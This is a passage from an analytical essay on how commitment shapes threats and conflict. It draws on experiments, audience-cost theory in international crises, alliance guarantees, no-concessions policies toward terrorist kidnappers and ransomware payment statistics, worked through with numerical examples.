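A conditional commitment can have the opposite effect by revealing private information. In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025), a seller offers to settle a buyer's claim over a faulty phone. Only the seller knows whether the fault is worth 50 or 150 points. If the buyer refuses, the case goes to trial, where the seller pays for the fault and each side pays 30 points in costs.

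Some sellers could promise to donate the value of the fault to a research fund if the case went to trial. This raised the cost of a trial from 80 to 130 for a seller with a minor fault, and from 180 to 330 for one with a serious fault. The promise was therefore cheaper for sellers with minor faults, and they used it more often. Buyers were more likely to accept offers that came with the promise, so fewer cases went to trial.

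But when a seller could have made the promise and did not, buyers sometimes took this as a sign of a weak case and rejected otherwise generous offers. All 2,041 participants played against a computer program, so the experiment does not show how two people would have treated each other.

Commitment can also reduce conflict by making it safer to wait. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studies a game in which one player becomes more likely to win a fight as the game goes on, which gives the other a reason to fight early. The declining player started fewer of these fights when the rising player could make credible promises.

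### How to test partial commitment

None of these experiments varies the binding probability *q* while keeping everything else the same. Chlaß and Miettinen compare no commitment with perfect commitment. In Chen and colleagues' study, responders choose a penalty for backing down, which is not the same as a chance that the commitment will fail. In the original worked example, there are no fires when *q* is 0 or 1, but 25% of threats end in a fire when *q* is 0.5, so an experiment that compared only the two extremes would not detect the rise and fall between them.

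The experiments also tend to pair the two sides automatically. Participants can choose how much to demand or what message to send, but not whether to pick a fight with someone they could have left alone. Much of the concern about better commitment is that more people would pick such fights.

A direct test could use the version of the worked example in which the cost of making a threat varies from 0 to 4. In each round, the threatener would learn this cost and decide whether to threaten. If the target refused, a computer would carry out the threat with probability *q*, which both players would know. Different groups would play with different values of *q*.

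If everyone cared only about their own payoffs, the results would look like this:

| Binding probability | Chances to threaten that are taken | Threats refused | Chances to threaten that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 75% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 25% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Researchers would need about 650 independent pairings at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6% to 11%. Chlaß and Miettinen had 768 pairings per version, but these weren't independent because the same people played repeatedly. A test with repeated rounds would therefore need more than 650 pairings at each level.

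Anger could change the pattern, because some threateners would probably still do harm after their commitment failed if they had the choice. This would add the most harm at low values of *q*. Researchers could compare a version in which a failed commitment automatically cancels the harm with one in which the threatener decides. They could also let both players try to commit at once, to test the prediction that clashes occur with probability *q*².

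## Do states that tie their hands fight more often?

Leaders differ in how much they stand to lose by going back on a public threat, and political scientists have spent three decades studying how those differences affect the risk of war. Researchers can't randomly assign binding probabilities to countries, as the experiment just described would do with its participants.

### Audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, a political penalty for retreating after a public threat or show of force. The penalty grows as the confrontation goes on, and the leader who faces the larger one is less likely to back down.

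In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a critical study of the theory, Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain that audience costs work in two ways in Fearon's account. They can reveal how much a leader cares about a dispute, because one who cares little would hesitate to risk the penalty for backing down. They can also give a leader a reason to fight over something he would otherwise have given up.

Suppose a leader would lose 3 by conceding an island and 8 by fighting a war over it. At the start, he would rather concede. If each day of public confrontation adds 1 to what he would lose by backing down, he would rather fight from the sixth day onwards. If the other leader can still back down with little loss, she will now do so. But if her losses are the same as his, both will start to prefer war on the same day, and they will fight over an island that neither initially thought was worth a war.

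Fearon expected elected leaders to face larger audience costs than most autocrats, because voters can remove them more easily. On this theory, democracies should win more of their crises, and two democracies should need fewer steps to reach a settlement. But a crisis between a democracy and an autocracy should be more likely to end in war, because the democracy has more reason to escalate. So it is unclear from the theory alone whether larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful.

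### Tying hands or sinking costs

A leader ties his hands when he stakes his public standing on a threat, because his standing suffers only if he backs down. He can instead sink costs by doing something expensive, such as calling up troops, which he must pay for whether or not he backs down. Fearon (1997) compares the two signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

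An example shows how both can be true. A challenger demands a territory that is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the defender, and only he knows its value. He would win a war half the time and would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not he won, so he would normally fight only if the territory was worth more than 40. There is a 25% chance that the challenger is willing to fight a defender who is certain to resist. Otherwise, she backs down once she is convinced that he will resist.

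If the defender can only sink costs, he has to spend 30 to convince the challenger that he will fight. If a smaller sum were enough, some defenders who were unwilling to fight would spend it, hope that she backed down, and give up the territory if she didn't. At 30, this bluff isn't worthwhile, so only defenders who value the territory at more than 40 send the signal.

If the defender can tie his hands, he might stake 20 on not backing down. He would then rather fight than retreat, however little the territory is worth to him. Because he never retreats, he never loses the 20, so the signal is worth sending whenever the territory is worth more than about 6.

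| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who send the signal | 60% | 94% |
| Chance of war once a defender has sent it | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of war overall | 15% | 24% |
| Defender's average gain | 16 | 39 |

The extra wars come from defenders who would otherwise have conceded. For example, a defender who values the territory at 20 and ties his hands keeps it peacefully three-quarters of the time. The rest of the time he fights a war that leaves him, on average, 10 worse off than conceding would have. His average gain is 12.5, so tying his hands is worth the risk.

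In *Military Threats*, Slantchev compares hand-tying and sunk-cost signals in a common framework and finds that the overall risk of war is higher with hand-tying because more states choose to escalate. Once a state has escalated, war is equally likely with either signal, because it depends only on whether the opponent is willing to fight. Fearon's term for the greater danger of hand-tying, "ex post" risk, might wrongly suggest that each hand-tying signal is more dangerous than a sunk-cost signal.

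Tying hands can lead to more wars but a smaller total loss. If the challenger also loses 20 in a war, fighting and signalling together waste an average of 24 per dispute when defenders sink costs, but only about 9 when they tie their hands. Most of the 24 is money that defenders spend to be believed. These figures count only the two sides' losses. If each war did more than about 170 worth of harm to other people, tying hands would be worse than sinking costs.

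### Military moves

Fearon treats mobilisation mainly as a sunk cost. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that calling up troops also makes a state more likely to win. This ties the state's hands by making fighting more attractive compared with conceding. It also makes resistance less attractive to the opponent, which a speech to voters cannot do.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all troops mobilised, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20. The challenger has 10 units of troops and would gain 100 from taking the territory.

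- If the defender also mobilises 10, she would win half the time and gain 30 on average from a war, so she fights.
- If he mobilises 20, she would win a third of the time and still gain about 13, so she fights.
- If he mobilises more than 40, she would win less than a fifth of the time and lose on average, so she backs down.

Mobilising 20 is the worst choice against this challenger because it makes the defender willing to fight without persuading her to give way. He might still choose it if troops are expensive and he thinks the territory is probably worth only 50 to her, since 20 would be enough if he were right. Slantchev argues that some wars begin like this, with each side committing too much while it is unsure about the other. By the time the fighting starts, both know that neither will retreat, but they have learned it too late to prevent the war.

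In *Military Threats*, Slantchev simulates crises with different stakes and balances of power. In most of them, the overall risk of war is lower when the defender can use military moves than when he can only tie his hands or sink costs. The main exceptions are crises in which the balance strongly favours the challenger. The gap is widest when both sides have vital interests at stake. If the balance slightly favours the defender in such a crisis, a purely political threat always leads to war. A military threat never does, because the defender mobilises so heavily that the challenger gives up.

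Similarly, in the shop example, when the threatened harm was large enough, every shopkeeper conceded well before commitment became perfect. But a threat on that scale is expensive, and Slantchev thinks powerful countries may have to mobilise more than the task requires, because small deployments cost them so little that opponents suspect a bluff. In 1994, the United States threatened to invade Haiti unless its military rulers stepped down. It assembled 18 warships and a force of 20,000, and 61 planes were already in the air before the rulers gave way.

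A threat can fail even if it is expensive to make and the target believes it. In late 1990, the United States doubled its forces in Saudi Arabia, which in Slantchev's view persuaded Saddam Hussein that it would fight to drive him out of Kuwait. War still followed, partly because American demands had grown and partly because Hussein overestimated what he could gain by fighting.

### When both leaders commit in public

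Hand-tying is less attractive if the opponent can do it too. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2005 model, leaders who make incompatible public commitments reach a settlement immediately but are penalized for backing down. Both can end up worse off than if neither had been able to commit.

Suppose two leaders would normally split 100 equally. If only one promises her voters a large share, she gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both make that promise, they still split the sum equally, but each loses 5 in political support for breaking it and is left with 45. Each leader does better by making the promise whatever the other does, so both make it and end up with 45 instead of 50, even though there is no war. This result applies when both would lose similar amounts of support by backing down.

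In *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) add private information. They point out that most models of audience costs assume that the disputed prize cannot be divided, although territory usually can be. When the prize can be divided, a state can use a public commitment to demand a larger share, so making one is a poor way to prove resolve.

Imagine a dissatisfied state wants part of a territory worth 1. There is a 40% chance that it is highly resolved, in which case it would get 0.5 from a war, after costs. Otherwise, it would get only 0.3. Its opponent would also get 0.3 from a war, so it would never give up more than 0.7. Without commitments, the opponent does best to offer 0.3, which leads to war if the dissatisfied state is highly resolved.

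A highly resolved leader might try to prevent this by publicly committing to at least 0.6. But a less resolved leader could make the same commitment and get the same larger offer, so the opponent couldn't tell them apart. Only a commitment to more than 0.7 would be convincing, because only a leader who was ready for war would make it. But that commitment also rules out every settlement the opponent would accept, so war happens even though the opponent now knows the leader is highly resolved.

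A more moderate commitment can prevent the war without revealing anything. If the dissatisfied state commits to accepting no less than 0.4 whether or not it is highly resolved, the opponent can no longer satisfy a less resolved leader with 0.3. Offering 0.4 and risking war now gives the opponent 0.48 on average, while offering 0.5 secures peace and leaves it with 0.5, so it offers 0.5. But if the chance of high resolve were 20% instead of 40%, the opponent would still offer 0.4 and risk war.

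### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

These models matter only if leaders suffer for backing down. In a 2007 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz asked Americans about a hypothetical crisis and found that they disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then retreated than of one who stayed out from the start. According to Snyder and Borghard, many respondents cited the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence as the reason for their disapproval.

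A political penalty for backing down does not commit a leader to fighting if the penalty for fighting would be larger. Trager (2011) notes in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the two. If a president's approval would fall by 10 points after an empty threat but by 20 after an unpopular war, voters would give him a reason to back down. The paper's two large survey experiments therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

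Leaders may also be able to explain a retreat. In a 2009 survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard cite, audience costs were much smaller when a president could point to new information that made backing down sensible.

Some evidence suggests that politicians take these signals seriously. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*) found that both hand-tying and sunk-cost signals affected how resolved the members thought a foreign leader was. Like Tomz's respondents, however, the members were judging a written scenario, where the threat is hard to overlook.

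Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They classified all the crises involving the United States by how clear the threat was and how the crisis ended, and surveyed those involving other democracies. They then studied several in detail, including the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They chose cases that ought to favour the theory because a leader had issued a clear ultimatum or national honour had become a public issue.

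The clearest evidence for audience cost theory would be a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out. The researchers found no such case. Audience costs played a secondary role in a few crises, but the public in those crises had wanted a hard line from the beginning.

The 1898 confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, shows why this is a problem for the theory. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his uncompromising correspondence with the French, which seemed to leave him no way to retreat. But the British public was already furious about the French advance, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Snyder and Borghard conclude that domestic opinion explains the commitment, not the reverse.

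Why voters would punish a leader for retreating may make little difference to the risk of war. If he would lose office by retreating, his hands are tied, whether the voters dislike broken threats or wanted to fight all along. But their reason does affect whether he can choose to become more committed. If Snyder and Borghard are right, he cannot do this simply by making a speech, because the public must already agree with the threat.

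Researchers have also struggled to show statistically that democracies make more credible threats. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reviewed the best-known studies and found that a large proportion of the cases in those studies contained no relevant threat. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), they examined a new collection of more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found little evidence that those made by democracies worked better. This weakens the claim that elections make threats credible, but it is weaker evidence against audience costs in general, since some autocrats also answer to people who can remove them.

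### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Audience costs may be rare in real crises because leaders take care to avoid them. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who examined twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences" or did not say when, where or how they would respond. Those who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight.

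Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues more broadly that states avoid tying their hands at all. Leaders and the societies they govern fear being dragged into the wrong war, especially a nuclear one, so they make commitments that they can still get out of. Reiter thus rejects the interpretation, held by Schelling and others, of much of the Cold War as a series of hand-tying devices. In their view, the few American troops in West Berlin were a tripwire, whose deaths would have forced the United States to intervene, and the United States staked its reputation on defending dozens of countries through its alliance treaties.

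If Reiter is right, better commitment devices might change little, because states would decline to use them. Most responders in Chen and colleagues' bargaining experiment also held back, setting penalties too low to make their commitments fully credible. But states hold back because they expect binding commitments to cause unwanted wars. Their restraint is therefore evidence that the danger is real, even though it helps explain why such wars seldom happen. It would also offer little protection from a leader who worried less than most about an unwanted war.

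Flexible threats are dangerous too, because an opponent may wrongly conclude that a leader is bluffing. Hand-tying would prevent this mistake, but the leader could no longer back down if the opponent turned out to be more determined than expected. Snyder and Borghard think unnecessary wars would be far more common if leaders locked themselves in before learning how determined their opponents were.

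### What crisis records leave out

Crisis records are a poor guide to how well threats work because they omit many of the most relevant threats. These omissions distort the evidence in more than one direction.

One group is the challenges that never happened because the defender was obviously ready to fight. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* argues that, as a result, the stronger a defender's interests appear before a crisis, the more often its threats during the crisis should fail. For example, two defenders might each face 100 potential challengers.

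| | Weak known interests | Strong known interests |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers who start a crisis | 80 | 20 |
| Challengers who back down when threatened | 40 | 5 |
| Wars | 40 | 15 |
| Threats that succeed | 50% | 25% |

The second defender fights far fewer wars, but a historian who looked only at crises would think its threats were half as effective. This is because only the most determined challengers confront it, and they are the least likely to back down.

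A leader who would be punished severely for backing down has good reason not to make empty threats, so the largest audience costs may never be observed. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made this point against attempts to count how often leaders are punished. Snyder and Borghard reply that audience costs can influence an opponent only if the leader runs some risk of incurring them, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats.

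Finally, a threat made in private may succeed without leaving a public record. Leaving such threats out of the data makes commitment look more peaceful than it is. In the hypothetical town with near-perfect commitment, 87 of the 90 threats succeeded, and a list of fires would have included none of them. If better commitment let strong countries quietly extract more concessions, researchers who count crises might mistake the result for peace.

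### Estimating the effect on peace

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) addresses this question directly with a model in which two countries repeatedly choose between peace, crisis and war while anticipating each other's future choices. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted the model to monthly data on 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007, including months in which nothing happened. About 95% of the observations were peaceful. A pair in crisis returned to peace the next month 72% of the time and went to war 9% of the time.

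They estimated each country's audience costs from how often it started disputes and how often it backed down, after allowing for trade, military strength and other factors, without assuming that democracies have higher costs. They then used the model to calculate what would happen if one country's audience costs rose slightly.

| Effect of a rise in one country's audience costs | Share of cases |
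|---|---|
| It starts disputes more often | 81% |
| It backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The two countries are at peace more of the time | 65% |

The first row supports the worry that credibility emboldens states that have it. But in most cases the effect on the opponent was larger, and peace became more common. When both countries' audience costs rose together, peace increased in 80% of pairs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco conclude that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful.

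This is the best evidence of its kind against the claim that partial gains in commitment increase conflict. But the percentages count pairs of countries and don't show how large the changes were, so a few pairs that became much more violent could outweigh many that became slightly more peaceful. They are also predictions from a fitted model, since nobody observed these countries' audience costs rising. And they describe small changes from existing levels, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a large improvement in commitment ability.

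The sample is also limited to pairs of countries with at least one recorded dispute, because the model cannot estimate audience costs for a country that has never been in one. This leaves out pairs that had always avoided disputes, perhaps because one side had always given way quietly. More credible commitments might start disputes between some of these countries, and the study could not detect it.

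### Promises to allies

An alliance ties hands differently, because the guarantor's promise to one country is also a threat to others. Protection may deter an attacker, but it may also encourage the protected state to pick fights, since the guarantor will bear part of the burden.

Suppose a protected state is considering whether to demand a border district from its neighbour. There is a 50% chance that the neighbour will give in, which would be worth 10 to the protected state. Otherwise there is a war, in which the protected state would lose 20 if it fought alone but only 5 with the guarantor's help. Without an ally, it would lose 5 on average by making the demand, so it doesn't make it. If it is certain of help, it would gain 2.5 on average, so it makes the demand. The guarantor's promise therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 50%.

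With these numbers, the protected state makes the demand only if it thinks the guarantor is more than about 67% likely to help. Suppose the neighbour is also considering an attack, and would gain 10 if the guarantor stayed out and lose 10 if it came. The neighbour will hold back if it thinks the chance of help is more than 50%. A promise that both sides believe to be 60% reliable would deter the attack without encouraging the demand, and raising its reliability above about 67% would be worse for peace. This is one rationale for deliberately vague guarantees, such as the traditional American position on Taiwan. But with different payoffs, the neighbour's threshold could easily be the higher of the two, and any promise strong enough to deter an attack would then also encourage the protected state to make its demand.

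A guarantor can avoid this difficulty by promising help only if the other side attacks first. The protected state then gains nothing from the promise if it starts the war itself, however reliable the promise is. How well this works depends on how reliably the guarantor can tell who started the war and how willing it is to abandon an ally that did.

Historical studies suggest that the risk of a dispute depends on what states have promised each other. In a 2003 study of disputes from 1816 to 1944, Brett Ashley Leeds found that states were less likely to become targets if allies had promised to defend them. But a potential attacker was more likely to start a dispute if its own allies had promised to join an offensive or if outside powers had promised to stay neutral. In 2011, Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis to 2001 and found that defence pacts discouraged attacks without making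 their members more aggressive.

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared hand-tying and sunk costs among the allies of nuclear powers. A formal alliance with a nuclear power tied the guarantor's hands, while stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil was a sunk cost. They found that the alliances helped deter attacks and that stationing weapons abroad added no clear benefit. The result supports the view that hand-tying can deter, but it doesn't show how the protected states used their greater security.

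In his 2012 book *Constructing International Security*, Brett Benson distinguishes promises that apply only if an ally is attacked from promises that apply however the fighting begins. He argues that the unconditional kind can embolden an ally that wants to change the status quo, and he found more support for this concern in a 2013 study with Patrick Bentley and James Lee Ray. These findings are compatible with those of Leeds and Johnson, because most defence pacts contain the kind of condition Benson recommends.

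The selection problem affects this evidence too. States often seek allies when they expect an attack, which could make alliances look less effective at deterring attacks than they are. Guarantors may also refuse to protect a reckless state or insist on strict conditions, so the countries that a firm promise would embolden most are among the least likely to have received one. Even if few existing allies have been emboldened, that does not show that guarantors could safely make the same promise to everyone.

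## What if targets can commit to refusing?

Targets can commit too, and an extortionist who sees that a shopkeeper has committed never to pay has no reason to threaten her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that she could stake her credibility on refusing by announcing publicly that she will never give in.

The target's vow to refuse deters the extortionist only if he believes it. In Clifton's threat game, he gains 5 from a successful threat and loses 2 if he carries out a failed one. If he can bind himself and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will pay despite her vow, he gains slightly on average by threatening her. If her vow is firm, neither of them can back down and the shop burns.

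### When only some targets are bound

Suppose that, in the worked example, the threatener's commitments hold half the time and a share *r* of shopkeepers are bound to refuse. The threatener knows *r* but can't tell which shopkeepers are bound. Of the rest, half concede and half refuse, as before.

Concessions now bring him 2(1 − *r*) per threat on average. A share 0.5 + 0.5*r* of shopkeepers refuse, and he burns half of their shops at a cost of 4 each, or 1 + *r* per threat on average. He therefore gains an average of 1 − 3*r* before the 0.16 cost of making the threat, so threats remain worthwhile until *r* reaches 0.28.

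Until *r* passes 0.28, he threatens as many shops as before but meets more refusals, so the share of threats that end in a fire rises from 25% to 32%. The two sides' total loss per threat rises from 2.91 to 4.10. Above 0.28, he stops making threats and the fires end.

The result is different if he can see which shopkeepers have committed to refusing, because he leaves them alone and threatens the others. The table compares the two cases in a town with 100 shops.

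| Shopkeepers bound to refuse | Threats if he can't tell who is bound | Fires | Threats if he can tell | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A visible vow to refuse protects only the person who makes it, while hidden vows protect nobody until they are common enough to protect the whole town. The same arithmetic applies to a single target whose vow holds with probability *r*, such as a government that has promised not to pay ransoms but might change its mind.

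Fires increase at first only because every threatener in the example has the same costs, so they all give up at the same value of *r*. If the cost of making a threat is instead spread evenly between 0 and 4, some threateners drop out as soon as *r* starts to rise. Fires then happen in about 6% of all chances to threaten when *r* is zero and 3% when *r* is 0.2, and they stop when *r* reaches a third. Partial refusal is therefore most dangerous where threats are so profitable that a few more refusals won't deter anyone from making them.

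More reliable threateners are also harder to deter. If the threatener's commitments always held, he would keep making threats until *r* reached 0.48. Every unbound shopkeeper would concede, so there would be no fires if none were bound. But he would burn the shop of every bound shopkeeper he threatened, so up to 48% of threats would end in a fire.

Shopkeepers may be reluctant to bind themselves. When the threatener can't tell who is bound, a bound shopkeeper loses 5 on average from a threat, compared with 3.75 for one who is free to choose. All shopkeepers benefit if enough of them bind themselves, but each would rather leave it to the others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion in general as a public goods problem of this kind. A law against paying could solve the problem by binding everyone at once, if people obeyed it.

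### Governments that vow never to negotiate

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses game theory to study when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating with terrorists who take hostages. In the model, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects how often attempts to take hostages fail. The terrorists then make an attempt if they expect to gain from it. If they succeed, the government can concede or refuse.

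Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list the conditions under which a vow to refuse would stop hostage-taking in this model. The terrorists must believe the vow and gain only from concessions. The government must know in advance how much it would lose by refusing, and it must spend enough on security to prevent successful attempts. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice.

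To see how the conditions interact, suppose the terrorists lose 2 by making an attempt and gain 10 from a concession, and 60% of attempts succeed in taking hostages.

- If they gain nothing from a refusal, they make an attempt only when the chance of a concession is above a third.
- If better security halves their success rate to 30%, that threshold rises to two-thirds, so a less reliable vow is enough to deter them.
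- If the publicity from a refused demand is worth 4 to them and the success rate is still 60%, they make an attempt even when the government is certain to refuse.

A government also has reason to doubt that it will keep its vow, because it makes the vow before it knows who the hostages will be. If terrorists capture people who matter enough to it, refusing may be worse for it than conceding. Sandler and Arce point to the Reagan administration, which traded arms for the release of three Americans in 1985 and 1986, and to Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot in 1974. They argue that a government could rule out such reversals only by restricting its discretion, for instance through a constitutional amendment.

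Even if a government keeps its promise to refuse, that promise doesn't bind anyone else. The American no-concessions policy dates from 1973 but has never stopped families, employers or other governments from paying, according to Jenkins's review for the RAND Corporation, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). In the 1970s, Argentina's government took a hard line with guerrillas who kidnapped officials. The guerrillas switched to kidnapping corporate executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. As with the visible vows in the table, the guerrillas shifted their threats to people who could still pay.

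### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The evidence that refusal deters kidnappers comes mainly from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers obtained concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the underlying rate of kidnappings to change over time. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a university press release, Sandler says that each hostage freed by a concession leads to about one more kidnapping.

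New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches a different conclusion. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad between 2001 and 2016. The largest number came from the United States, which officially refuses to make concessions.

| | Policy | Hostages taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses concessions | 225 |
| Italy | Reportedly pays | 148 |
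| France | Reportedly pays | 143 |
| United Kingdom | Refuses concessions | 137 |

New America finds no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens are taken, but a large difference in what happens to them afterwards. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. Americans were about a fifth of hostages but 41 of the 90 whom captors murdered.

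The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings of a group's citizens increase after concessions. New America compares totals between countries, which also depend on how many citizens a country has in dangerous places and how much kidnappers want to capture them. If refusal had cut the number of American hostages from 350 to 225, Americans would still be at the top of the list.

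The two studies also cover different kidnappers. Brandt and colleagues examine terrorist kidnappings, whereas New America includes pirates, who may not care about a government's policy if a shipping company will pay. Neither study compares targets who always refuse with targets who always pay. According to Jenkins, in the data Brandt and colleagues used, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the countries known for conceding between 2001 and 2013.

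Still, concessions may not have caused all the additional kidnappings. Jenkins suggests that al-Qaeda may have taken many Europeans because it was operating in former French North Africa, where they were easier to find than Americans. A 2015 study of jihadist kidnappings by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, which Jenkins also reviews, found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who was taken. Kidnappers who learn a victim's nationality only after seizing her can't have chosen her because of her government's policy.

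The differences in hostages' fates are hard to interpret too. Americans and Britons may be more likely to die because their governments won't pay, or because jihadists are especially hostile to countries that have fought them. Jenkins reports that jihadist groups murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6% of theirs. British policy was the same in both cases, so the captors' motives must matter, although private ransoms probably saved some of the hostages held by other kidnappers.

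France announced a harder line after a failed rescue in 2010, which allows a comparison within one country. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came during or after that rescue. But at least five of those 12 were connected to attempted or threatened raids, and France still paid some ransoms, so the deaths are weak evidence about the effect of refusal alone.

Both findings could be true and still leave the choice of policy unclear, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose jihadists would kidnap 100 citizens of a country that refused to pay and 187 if it conceded, using the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. At the American release rate, 75 of the 100 would not be freed, compared with about 36 of the 187 at the European rate. Refusal would then nearly halve the number of people kidnapped but roughly double the number not freed. This probably exaggerates the benefit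 of paying, because some captors would kill Americans whatever their government offered. It also leaves out the violence that ransoms fund.

### Carrying out a threat to impress the next target

A kidnapper who kills his hostage loses her ransom, but he may collect the next one more easily because his reputation makes his later threats more credible.

In the shop example, setting a fire costs the threatener 4. Suppose it also makes later shopkeepers more afraid of him, so that 65% of them concede instead of 50%. Each concession is worth 4, so the fire gains him an average of 0.6 for every later shopkeeper he threatens. If he expects to threaten at least seven, he will burn the shop even though nothing binds him to do it. If half of the later shopkeepers were bound to refuse, he would burn it only if he expected to threaten at least 14.

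Refusing to pay can be dangerous for a target when others still pay. Jenkins reports that terrorists sometimes kill American hostages to gain leverage over other countries whose citizens they also hold. Kidnappers with many captives may likewise kill some to make the families or employers of the rest pay faster. If one government will never pay, a kidnapper can kill its citizens without giving up a ransom.

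The fates of Islamic State (ISIS) hostages in Syria fit this pattern. According to New America, ISIS murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity, but it released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. This doesn't prove that ISIS killed the Americans to pressure European governments, because it also used executions as propaganda and to attract recruits. If no government paid, killing hostages would no longer help ISIS collect ransoms, but it would still be useful as propaganda.

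### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs have made far more threats than political kidnappers have, and most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. In a typical attack, a gang breaks into an organisation's computers, locks or steals its files, and demands money to restore them or keep them private.

Estimates of how many victims pay vary because they cover different groups. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* and ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) report figures from Coveware, which helps organisations respond to attacks and counts its own clients. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) describes Ransomnews's analysis of victims' public disclosures, which probably misses many who paid quietly.

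| Share of victims who paid | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 78.9% in 2022; 62.8% in 2024 | 28% | No figure |
| Coveware | No figure | 23% in the third quarter | 19% in the second quarter |
| Ransomnews | More than 29% at first | Just under 8% | Just under 9% up to August |

Refusal has not stopped the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, though victims had confirmed only 247 of them. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims on the gangs' websites in the same months, also a record.

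These counts may exaggerate the increase, because gangs mainly use their websites to name victims who haven't paid. If gangs attacked 1,000 organisations and the share that paid fell from 50% to 20%, the number they could name would rise from 500 to 800 without any additional attacks.

Attacks have also become less profitable on average. LeMagIT's *Rançongiciel : comment les défenses progressent malgré la hausse des attaques* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that total ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025, to $820 million, while claimed attacks rose by 50%. These figures imply that income per claimed attack fell by about 39%.

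Gangs may continue anyway partly because publishing stolen files costs them almost nothing, whereas burning a shop costs the threatener in the worked example 4. If carrying out threats were free in the example, the threatener would continue until 92% of shopkeepers were bound to refuse. By then, only 4% of his targets would be paying, and 48% of his threats would end in harm. A few very large ransoms can also make up for many refusals. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's clients paid a median of $150,000 but an average of almost $1.9 million. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the high average largely to a gang that threatened to publish law firms' confidential records.

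Gangs often carry out their threats. When the Swiss train manufacturer Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million in July 2026, the gang published 201 gigabytes of the company's data. The state of Berlin refused a demand for about $2.3 million, and a different gang published more than 5 terabytes, including citizens' personal information. Publishing brings no money from the victim who refused, but, as with the kidnappers, it may persuade the next one to pay.

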